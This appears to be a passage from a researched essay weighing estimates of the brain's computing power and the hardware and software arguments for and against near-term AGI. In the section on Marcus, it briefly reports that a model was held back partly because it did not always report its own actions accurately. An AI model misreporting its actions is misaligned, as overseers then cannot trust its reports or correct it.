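In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) checked the figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of this power, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain to chess. This is a loose check, since a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded plausible too. Moravec also attributed AI's slow progress to a lack of computing power. From 1960 to 1990, he argued, researchers' budgets shrank about as fast as computers got cheaper, so their programs still ran at about a million instructions per second, roughly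 the power of an insect's brain. When the machines improved in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognize speech.

Moravec concluded that computing power sets the pace of AI. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. He expected the robots themselves to take much longer, and in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that machines of this power would start rivaling human intelligence by 2050.

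The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead counted connections between neurons. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. The *Singularity is Near Appendix* (2005) halves the brain estimate but keeps the date, because a factor of two hardly matters when computing power doubles every year or so.

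Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. In 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a $1,599 gaming graphics card that does about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's forecast missed by his own standard of 2 × 10^16, which is about 240 times the card's speed. AI programs can use less precise arithmetic, though, which closes part of that gap.

Neither man thought hardware alone would produce AGI. Kurzweil called it necessary but not sufficient, and his date for human-level AI, 2029, left several years for software. In a later talk, *The Singularity*, he described the software as the more controversial half of his forecast. He expected it to come from scanning the brain and copying its methods region by region. AI companies instead got their software mostly by training large networks on text.

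### Carlsmith's four methods

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computing power, in a 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The project grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then one of the foundation's technical advisers, and Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do. That is easier than finding the minimum, since a better design than the brain's might need far fewer.

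The *mechanistic method* counts the signals between brain cells. A neuron sends out an electrical pulse, or spike, which reaches other neurons through junctions called synapses and makes them more or less likely to fire. The sum is:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse = FLOP/s

The low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain assumes 10^14 synapses, each receiving 0.1 spikes per second, and one FLOP per spike, which gives 10^13 FLOP per second. The high end assumes 10^15 synapses, one spike per second and 100 FLOP per spike to allow for complications, which gives 10^17. Computing whether each of the brain's 10^11 neurons fires adds an amount in the same range. Carlsmith was less sure about learning, but he thought it would probably fit within the range too.

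The *functional method* starts with the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec's retina estimate is an example, but it leaves out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changing light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith also scaled up from an image classifier that uses 10^9 FLOP per picture. He had to guess what share of the brain does this job and how much better people are at it. His guesses, which he called "very made-up", gave a range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

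The *limit method* estimates a ceiling on the brain's computation from its power use, about 20 watts. Landauer's principle says that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A perfectly efficient conventional computer running on 20 watts could therefore do between 10^19 and 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, depending on how many bits each operation erases. The ceiling isn't strict, because the brain may compute in a way that erases fewer bits.

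The *communication method* compares how fast brains and computers move information. One such comparison suggested that the brain does no better than a single V100, an Nvidia data-center chip from 2017, which would mean 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Another gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, though Carlsmith did not check either comparison.

He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. For one type of brain model, his median was also around 10^15. Computers available in 2020 already covered the estimates he found most plausible. A V100 performed about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed 4 × 10^17 and cost about $1 billion.

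Some researchers think that all estimates of the brain's computation that add up activity at synapses are far too low. Dettmers (2015) argued that the true figure is orders of magnitude larger, partly because proteins inside a neuron process information even when the neuron doesn't fire. Carlsmith answers that a process inside a cell matters to thought only if it changes the signals the cell sends. Most of the extra processes are also slower or less precise than spikes, so a model can summarize them with little computation. That seems right, but neuroscientists still can't reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs in a behaving animal. Scaling up a detailed network model of a single neuron to the whole brain could imply 10^21 FLOP/s.

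### Byrnes's gaming PC

In January 2023 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that one gaming PC is probably enough to run a human-level AGI. He gave a 75% chance that a PC with an RTX 4090 could do so at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC sold in 2033 could do so at at least a fifth of human speed. He set a high standard for AGI, the ability to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. But he also assumed that its developers had already spent a few years making the program efficient.

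Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic sum but uses only 10^14 synapses. He thinks the higher count wrongly treats all neurons like the best-connected ones in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, this gives 10^13 to 10^14 spikes reaching synapses each second. He allows one FLOP for each, because a neuron's role in a computation may be much simpler than its biology. Similarly, a full physical description of a transistor takes dozens of parameters, but in a digital chip it works as a switch.

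He then argues that even this is too generous. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can do so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which takes vastly longer. Simulating neurons is like the second approach. Programmers who understood the brain's method could write it directly for a silicon chip, and Byrnes thinks this might save another factor of 100, though he doesn't justify that number. He therefore calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound.

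His memory estimate is more original but less certain. He guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would fit into about 100 gigabytes (GB) and holds about 100 times as much verbal knowledge as any person. A person's verbal knowledge would then take about 1 GB. If it occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 GB, and an RTX 4090 can read that much 100 times a second.

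In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 GB after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also admitted that he had confused the knowledge a brain uses with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of many possible ideas, most of them wrong, before it can tell which are right. He left his headline probabilities unchanged because he had already allowed for such errors.

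The correction is a bigger problem for the gaming PC than that suggests. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, which is enough to hold 10 GB but not 100 GB. The PC would have to keep most of the knowledge in slower memory and fetch it when needed. That could still work if people use only a small part of what they know at any moment, as Byrnes believes.

Estimates of the computing power needed to run an AGI vary enormously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has said he wouldn't be surprised if an AGI could eventually run on a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work on the software. In early 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus was that running an AGI would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first AGI, even though the question set a lower bar for AGI than Byrnes did.

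### How many AGIs could today's chips run?

Based on chip sales, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia data-center chip that does about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the stock could do about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Companies have installed many more chips since, so the last column of this table is too low for December 2026. The Blackwell column uses about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on this kind of chip.

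| FLOP/s for one AGI | RTX 4090s needed | Blackwell GPUs needed | AGIs on 15 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Byrnes's upper bound) | 1.2 | 0.04 | 150 million |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's best guess) | 12 | 0.4 | 15 million |
| 10^17 (top of the mechanistic range) | 1,200 | 40 | 150,000 |
| 10^21 (under 10% chance of needing more) | 12 million | 400,000 | 15 |

The table assumes chips run at peak speed, but in real use they often reach a third of that or less. Even so, the chips already installed could run at least a few AGIs in every row, and millions at Carlsmith's best guess.

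Current language models allow a rough comparison with the brain. At two operations per parameter, a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s to write ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but models that now prove famous theorems may well use less computation per second than most estimates for the brain. That suggests a brain's worth of computation is plenty for mathematics, though it is weaker evidence about abilities the models still lack.

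### Sparse wiring and memory

The brain's wiring is a poor fit for GPUs. Each neuron connects to a tiny share of the others, and most neurons are silent at any moment. GPUs reach their advertised speeds only when they multiply large, dense matrices. One critic of Byrnes calculated that a simulation using such matrices would have to update 10^15 connections, most of them zeros, 100 times a second. That takes 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^14.

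A program could skip the zeros, but then the chip would spend most of its time waiting for data. It would have to fetch about one byte from memory for every operation, or 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12, so on this view one AGI needs about 100 of these gaming cards.

Byrnes replies that AI doesn't have to copy the brain's wiring. A thought might take a third of a second, and he estimates that the brain's language areas use about ten times as many operations in that time as GPT-3 uses to process and learn from a piece of text. By his critic's figures, the two are about equal. Either way, a network built for GPUs isn't far less efficient than the brain, at least for language.

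Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. An engineer who works on AI chips assigned one byte to each of 68 trillion synapses, for a total of 68 terabytes, and concluded that an AGI would need 960 data-center GPUs and perhaps $50 million of equipment. Moravec had similarly estimated the brain's memory at about 100 terabytes. If the engineer is right, the stock of 15 million H100-equivalents could run about 15,000 AGIs instead of the 15 million in the table. Byrnes thinks counting synapses greatly overstates how much a brain knows, because a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses.

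Copies of an AI can also share memory, which brains can't do. When a company serves a language model to many customers, it uses one set of parameters for many conversations at once, so each number fetched from memory can be used in all of them. This greatly eases both problems. But copies can't share parameters this way if each one has to keep rewriting its own as it learns, as a brain does. An AGI that learned like that might need much more memory per copy than today's models.

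These objections significantly weaken the claim that one gaming PC is enough, but they matter much less for whether data centers could run AGI, since even the engineer considered $50 million a trivial sum for an AI company.

### From running an AGI to creating one

Creating an AGI may take far more computation than running it. Moravec allowed for this in 1998 when he imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would do the training once and copy the result into every robot.

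Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work to estimate how much computation training would take. In a 2020 draft report, she estimated when a company could afford to train a *transformative* model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the training with several biological quantities, which she called *biological anchors*, and gave each a weight. The medians below, taken from Epoch AI's summary, are in FLOP and assume the AI methods of 2020.

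| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

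The remaining 10% covered the chance that all of these are too low.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s for about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, performs 10^24 FLOP. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* gives Cotra's estimate that this much computing cost about $10 million in 2019. She thought 10^24 FLOP was much too low, because engineers' first designs are usually less efficient than nature's. She assumed that AI would need about 1,000 times as much computing.

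To estimate the computation done by evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a tiny worm, which runs at about 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. Even this total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

The three brain-sized networks differ in how long the model must work on a task before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. This takes about a second if the task is predicting the next word, but might take years if the task is running a company. A model that needed millions of trials that long would be extremely expensive to train. Cotra considered the time required per trial the largest uncertainty in her report.

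Cotra's median date was 2050, with about an 8% chance before 2030. In 2022 she moved the median to around 2040, partly because she had chosen a less demanding threshold. She now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would soon lead to everything else, and that companies might train such AI on short tasks alone. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes her late date mainly to software, because effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while her assumptions implied 3.6-fold. Tom Davidson's later version of the model gives a date of 2030 when its growth rates are updated. In January 2026 Cotra put the chance of near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year at 10%, according to a summary of her post from the blog Planned Obsolescence.

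Training runs passed the unadjusted lifetime figure years ago. Training PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. 100,000 Blackwell GPUs running at a third of their peak speed would do 10^24 FLOP in a little over three hours.

PaLM wasn't an AGI, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. People who think only software is missing conclude that the brain has a far better way of learning, which researchers haven't found yet. The small size of the genome gives this view some support. As Moravec noted, the genome contains only a few billion bits, less than a gigabyte, so evolution can't have passed down much detailed knowledge. It may instead have passed down a compact method of learning that people could discover and write as a program.

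But a compact method can still be very hard to find, just as a short password can take a very long time to guess. Evolution found this one through an enormous search, which the lifetime figure doesn't include. PaLM and its successors learn less efficiently than a child, but that is equally consistent with someone finding the missing simple idea next year or in fifty years.

Whether the installed stock of chips could create an AGI also depends heavily on the anchor. At a third of peak speed, 15 million H100-equivalents would do 10^28 FLOP in 23 days, but 10^32 would take more than 600 years. If software has become three times as efficient every year since 2020, and those gains carry over to AGI, the 600 years would fall to less than one. Even with those gains, the medium-task figure would take about 260 years, and the evolution figure would be far more than these chips could do.

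### If the software arrives suddenly

If today's chips are enough and only an idea is missing, the world has a *hardware overhang*, a stock of chips that could run many copies of a new kind of AI as soon as its software exists. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies future technologies, asked in an early essay whether the "secret sauce" of AI might be discovered only after the computing power to run a human mind had become cheap and plentiful.

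An AGI that ran on existing chips would spread as fast as its owners could copy files and free up machines, whereas most new technologies spread no faster than factories can build them. If each AGI needed 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess, one site with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs could run about 80,000 AGIs at a third of peak speed. At the same utilization, the 15 million H100-equivalents could run five million. Working all 168 hours of the week, those five million would put in as many hours as 21 million people with 40-hour jobs, even if each thought no faster than a person.

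Sam Altman argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner would be safer because less of an overhang would have built up and the change would come more slowly. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that. If a gaming PC can run an AGI, the necessary hardware is already in homes all over the world, and controls on large data centers couldn't contain the software once it leaked.

The overhang would be much smaller if AGI came from steadily enlarging today's models. The first AGI might then need most of a large data center to run, and its owner would have to take chips from earlier models that were already bringing in revenue. At 10^17 FLOP/s per AGI, the same 100,000 GPUs could run only about 800 copies, and further growth would require better software or more chips.

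## The case that AGI is not near: missing abilities and limits on hardware

People who doubt that AGI is near give two reasons. Some think today's models lack abilities that more computing power won't supply, and others think computing power can't keep growing fast enough. Existing hardware might still be enough if only an idea is missing, because somebody could find it next year and run the result on chips that companies already own. But if present methods would work and just need far more computation, slower progress in chips could delay AGI for a long time.

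### Failures on unfamiliar problems

Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and can fail badly on others. In one early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even numbers, which end in 0. Given an odd number such as 1111, the network output 1110, because no training example had required a 1 in the last place. A person who had seen the same examples would probably have realized that the rule was to copy.

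Today's language models learn from so much text that few everyday questions are unfamiliar to them. Marcus thinks the flaw remains in rarer cases. According to R&D World, in an October 2025 talk at the Royal Society he mentioned models that can't label the parts of an elephant, that draw five hands when someone asks for three, and that produce wiring diagrams that could kill someone. He also said that scaling laws are only observed regularities, like Moore's Law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip), which stopped holding.

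*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, makes a similar objection to the claim that AGI is already here. The paper, a reply to the San Diego academics' Comment in *Nature*, argues that such claims confuse high test scores, which companies can often game, with the real-world flexibility that AGI originally meant.

In an interview published on 7 November 2026, Marcus said that AI companies have stopped relying on larger models alone but won't admit it. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he thinks they have surrounded their models with conventional software since late 2023. He regards this as *neurosymbolic* AI, the mixture of neural networks and explicit rules that he recommended in 2022. An example of such software became public on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming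 agent, Claude Code. The code ran to more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs an action and the program carries it out.

The number of lines of code doesn't show where the ability comes from, though. This kind of code manages permissions, tools and memory, and would accomplish little with a weak model. The Infobae columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls writing rules for every case until 2025 because a model left to run for ten steps on its own would stray from the task. That suggests the models have improved along with the software around them.

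Marcus's own case is also weaker if companies have already adopted the hybrid he recommended, because its absence is then no longer a reason to expect a delay. His complaint about reliability has held up better. Claude Opus 4.6 still failed a few very short tasks, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model didn't always report its own actions accurately.

### Models of the physical world

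Yann LeCun also thinks that larger language models will never reach human level, though he mocked Marcus's 2022 article when it came out, as Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025). LeCun wants AI to have a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will change if the AI takes a particular action. A robot with a world model could consider several ways of moving a glass, predict that one would knock it off the table, and choose another. LeCun's design predicts an abstract description of the next moment instead of every pixel, because most visual detail, such as the exact motion of leaves, is unpredictable and irrelevant. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems.

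LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the world. By his figures, reported in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, a typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at 12 hours a day. Yet he says a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch than the largest model has in training.

That comparison depends on how one counts. If a child is awake for 16,000 hours in four years, and the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the brain receives about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes. Thirty trillion tokens, at three or four bytes each, come to about the same. Much of the visual data is also repetitive, and children born blind still learn to reason well. The amount of data therefore can't be the whole explanation, although acting in the world and seeing the results may still teach things that text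 doesn't.

In the same interview, LeCun described a language model as a system with enormous memory and retrieval ability, not one that invents new solutions. This is no longer a good description. In November 2026, Claude helped to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which it could not simply have retrieved because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

In September, two months before that proof, LeCun repeated his criticism at the European Conference on Computer Vision in Malmö. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, and cites the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that it shows when people must act without the knowledge they need. According to a German commentary on the speech, summarized in etailment's *LLMs sind keine AGI* (2026), AI ranks behind even goldfish by this standard. That is now plainly wrong for mathematics, but mathematics has fixed rules and checkable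 answers, which most unfamiliar situations in the physical world lack.

### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by how many skills it has. Suppose two programs play a game equally well, but one practiced for an hour and the other for a thousand years. By his definition, the one that practiced for an hour is more intelligent.

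In 2024 Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI. He said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years because language models had drawn money away from other approaches. Afifi-Sabet repeated the remark in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* and added that no model had come close to the target score on Chollet's test.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, although it needed a special adapter. The puzzles come without instructions, so the score is direct evidence that a model can work out new rules quickly, and it makes the claim that models lack this ability hard to accept.

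But Chollet's definition also counts the experience a system had before the test. Astra had already trained on far more text than anybody could read, so its score doesn't show that it became a quick learner efficiently. This matters a great deal to a theory of intelligence but less to a forecast of what AI will do, because a company pays for training once and every copy of the model has the resulting abilities.

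### Learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents were about a decade away, and one of his main reasons was that they can't learn continually. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless other software saves it. Karpathy soon became much more impressed with agents, but he has noted that the best models can solve complex mathematics problems and still struggle with what he calls "some very dumb problems".

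An AI system can keep new information in the text of its current session, in saved notes or in the model's parameters. The session text disappears when the session ends. Notes last, but the model has to find and read the right one each time, and some skills are hard to write down. Changing the parameters makes the learning permanent, but training on new material can damage older abilities, and each customer would need a separate set of changes. Most companies therefore rely on notes between large rounds of training.

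Retraining a model for one workplace can be cheap. Dettmers (2026), in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, describes a method that a small team at the Allen Institute for AI developed, which others can use on their own private code:

1. The team gives a capable model a working program, picks one of its functions at random, and tells the model there is a bug somewhere after that function, whether or not there is one.
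2. The model looks for the bug and usually finds something to improve, such as a missing check or inaccurate documentation.
3. The model writes a bug report from its own change, then starts again from the original program and the report, and produces a second change.
4. If the two changes overlap enough, the records of this work become training material for a smaller model. Nobody runs tests to check that the changes are right.

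Dettmers says that a 32-billion-parameter model can match or beat its teacher on the private code after a couple of GPU-days of this training. The model gains lasting knowledge of one body of code from training data that nobody has fully verified. But it learns from a single batch of prepared exercises, not from each day's mistakes. DeepMind compared models with people in March 2026 and found that models still trailed the average person at learning from experience.

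### Vague instructions and physical work

Dettmers also tried to automate a more ordinary task, his email. He spent more than 100 hours over two months building an agent to sort messages and draft replies, then timed himself and found that he was faster with plain Gmail.

In Dettmers's illustrative figures, reading an email takes him a minute and answering it takes 30 seconds. With the agent, he needs 10 to 30 seconds to find and read a draft, and often another minute to correct it. The agent saves him at most 20 seconds per email, so he would have to answer at least 18,000 emails to recover the 100 hours. The agent could write emails well enough, but only Dettmers knew what he wanted to say, so he had to check every draft.

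He published this in January 2026, and better models have appeared since. The difficulty is still common in work where no program can check the result. Models designed some tests for METR's November update, but METR's researchers found none of them useful. In Naam's comparison with real work, the tasks models could complete were much shorter than METR's tests would suggest.

The gap is wider in physical work. A robot can't learn from trillions of free examples as a language model does, because somebody has to collect the data with real machines. Dettmers thinks this will always cost too much for general-purpose robots. He also thinks they have little to offer, since specialized machines already do most factory work better and few people need help with chores such as unloading a dishwasher. His argument leaves out a lot of work, including construction, nursing and repairs. Slow progress in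 robotics is evidence that AGI is not near only if the definition of AGI includes physical tasks. Dettmers defines it that way, which is part of the reason he says AGI will never happen.

### How many researchers agree

The most frequently cited evidence that researchers share these doubts is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025 in a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

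The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, so the people who build the largest models were a small minority. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning. Of those, 61.8%, or about 160 people, said human-level reasoning would require symbolic methods to make up at least half of the techniques used.

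The survey also didn't ask when AGI would arrive. A researcher who expected somebody to find the missing idea by 2028 could still have called scaling alone unlikely to work. AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and agents could handle only short tasks. The result is decent evidence that most academic researchers then expected AGI to need new ideas, but weak evidence that they thought it was far off. The report's chapter on robots concluded that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to human-level machines that act in the physical world.

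### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

The hardware argument doesn't depend on any missing ability. Dettmers made it at length in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 essay. He had spent years finding ways to run models with less memory, and left that research in 2024 partly because the returns were diminishing.

He starts from the need to bring data to where a chip does arithmetic. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient, but they help less with moving data, and he says the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. That is why processors have a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units and larger, slower ones farther away. He writes that engineers could easily build a chip that does 10^19 operations a second, but that no memory could supply it with data quickly enough.

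Nvidia's specifications for its main data-center chips show how this has changed. The figures are all for 16-bit arithmetic, so they leave out gains from using less precise numbers.

| Chip | Announced | Operations per second | Bytes from memory per second | Operations per byte | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 0.9 × 10^12 | 139 | 300 W |
| A100 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2.0 × 10^12 | 153 | 400 W |
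| H100 | 2022 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 3.35 × 10^12 | 295 | 700 W |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2024 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 8.0 × 10^12 | 313 | 1,200 W |

A Blackwell GPU has to do about 300 operations per byte it fetches from memory to run at full speed. When a model writes for a single user, it does two operations with each parameter per token. At two bytes per parameter, this is one operation per byte, or about 0.3% of what the chip could do. Serving 100 users at once can raise the figure to about 30%, because each parameter fetched is used for all of them, but each conversation also has its own data to fetch.

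### The rising cost of each improvement

Dettmers thinks that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018, and that later gains came from features that engineers can add only once. The clearest example is the use of less precise numbers. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 roughly doubles the speed and halves the memory, and going from 8 to 4 does so again. Dettmers's own research suggests that there is little to gain from going below 4 bits. He expects that improvements in how racks of chips work together will run out in 2026 or 2027.

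The table partly supports this claim. Progress since 2018 has been slower than Nvidia's headline speeds suggest, but it hasn't stopped. From the V100 to Blackwell, speed rose twentyfold in seven years, but power use quadrupled, so operations per unit of energy rose only fivefold. The V100 cost about $10,000, and Huang put the price of a Blackwell GPU at $30,000 to $40,000, so performance per dollar rose five- to sevenfold. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) similarly concludes that better performance has generally come with higher energy use and higher prices, unlike the gains in ordinary processors in the late twentieth century.

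The slowdown matters because each step in AI takes much more compute than the last. In Hoffmann's formula, a hundred times the compute only halves the avoidable error. Dettmers describes the general rule as "linear progress needs exponential resources", and he argues that rapid GPU improvements used to supply most of those resources. At the rate in the table, a company with a fixed budget would wait eight to ten years for ten times the compute. It can get it sooner only by spending more, and Dettmers thought in December 2025 that this could continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years".

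He also applies the rule to ideas. Once researchers have worked on a problem for a long time, most new ideas refine old ones and add little. He considers the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, close to the physical optimum. He thinks a superintelligence could fill gaps in human knowledge but couldn't improve itself without limit.

This rule is hard to apply because linear progress on one measure can be exponential progress on another. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is linear, but over the same period the length of task they can complete has doubled about every four months. Dettmers had also suggested that AI progress might be reaching a plateau, and 2026 brought no sign of one. But his deadline for scaling is the end of 2027, so it's too early to say he was wrong about that.

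He does expect AI to be widely useful and to improve gradually. In January 2026 he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and said that AI had produced over 95% of the text of his essay against AGI, mostly from his own dictation.

### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, answered within days with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his argument. Fu accepts that there are physical limits but thinks AI is nowhere near them, because companies use their current chips so poorly. Leading training runs often achieve only about 20% of the chips' peak speed. When companies run finished models, the figure is often below 10%, largely because the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

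This leaves substantial room for improvement, but companies can make these gains only once. Raising training from 20% to 60% of peak would triple the useful compute from the same chips. Training compute has recently grown about fourfold a year, so tripling it would equal less than ten months of growth at that pace. Going from 5% to 50% of peak when running models would equal about 20 months. Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers, one of the features Dettmers thinks engineers have nearly exhausted.

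Fu's other main point has held up well. He calls models a lagging indicator, because those available in late 2025 were trained on older hardware, and clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs had not yet produced any models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out two and a half years after Nvidia announced the Blackwell chips that OpenAI used to train it. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicted a similar delay for Google's Ironwood chips, whose smallest system has 50 terabytes of closely linked memory. Nesov thought the large clusters under construction in 2026 could lead to models with tens of trillions of parameters around the end of the year, ten times the size of earlier ones. Even if chips stopped improving today, models would probably keep improving for a year or two as developers caught up with the hardware.

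Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast in January 2026 (*The End of GPU Scaling?*). They still disagreed about hardware but agreed that AI's impact depends on how widely people use it. Fu thought agents had become good enough to help write *kernels*, the small programs that control a chip's arithmetic. If he is right, AI can help raise the low utilization he complains about.

Slower improvement in chips also wouldn't stop companies from making more of them. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate sources of growth, each with its own limit. Production growth depends on money, electricity and factories.

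### Money, electricity and parts

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. Another four years of 80% growth would bring annual spending to nearly $8 trillion in 2030. That would require revenue on the order of $10 trillion, which Todd thinks only something close to AGI could earn. Alphabet and Meta are already spending more cash than their businesses bring in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026).

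Electricity grows much more slowly than spending. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World. The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. AI's share of that increase is about 44 gigawatts of continuous power. If each Blackwell GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is enough for about 20 million of them, or 50 million H100-equivalents. This is a little over three times the world's stock at the start of 2026.

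By comparison, the world's AI computing capacity grew about a thousandfold in the four years after the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Growth was so fast partly because factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. There is no similar reserve of electricity to redirect. More efficient chips would get more computing from the same supply, so Dettmers's argument about GPUs matters even to companies with plenty of money.

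The Energy Agency also names several shortages that money can't quickly fix. Projects are waiting for grid connections, and planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than their local grids can supply. Transformers and other power equipment are scarce. Memory is also scarce, as is capacity for advanced packaging, in which a factory joins a processor and its memory into one closely connected unit. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity can leave a manufacturer with finished processors that it can't sell as AI chips.

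These limits make it unlikely that the total stock of chips will keep growing at its recent rate until 2030. They restrict the largest training runs less. The 100,000 Blackwell GPUs that trained Astra were equivalent to under 2% of the world's stock at the start of the year, so a company could train a much larger model by using a bigger share.

### Does the build-out contradict the claim about current hardware?

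Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on more hardware, and most of the money buys existing kinds of chip. This is consistent with the claim that existing kinds of chip are enough for AGI, but harder to reconcile with the claim that the chips already installed are enough.

Even then, companies would have good reasons to buy more chips, including the need to serve paying customers. In spring 2026, Second Thoughts described frequent outages at Anthropic and at least three occasions when clumsy attempts to free up computing capacity made Claude Code worse. A company with that problem would want more chips even if it already had enough to create an AGI.

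Competition also gives companies a reason to train models inefficiently. Trask's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* gives the example of a company that can train a model for $10 million in eight months or for $100 million in three. It will choose the expensive run because the leading model attracts the best staff, investors and customers. The title's suggestion that demand is distorted about a millionfold goes much further than this example supports.

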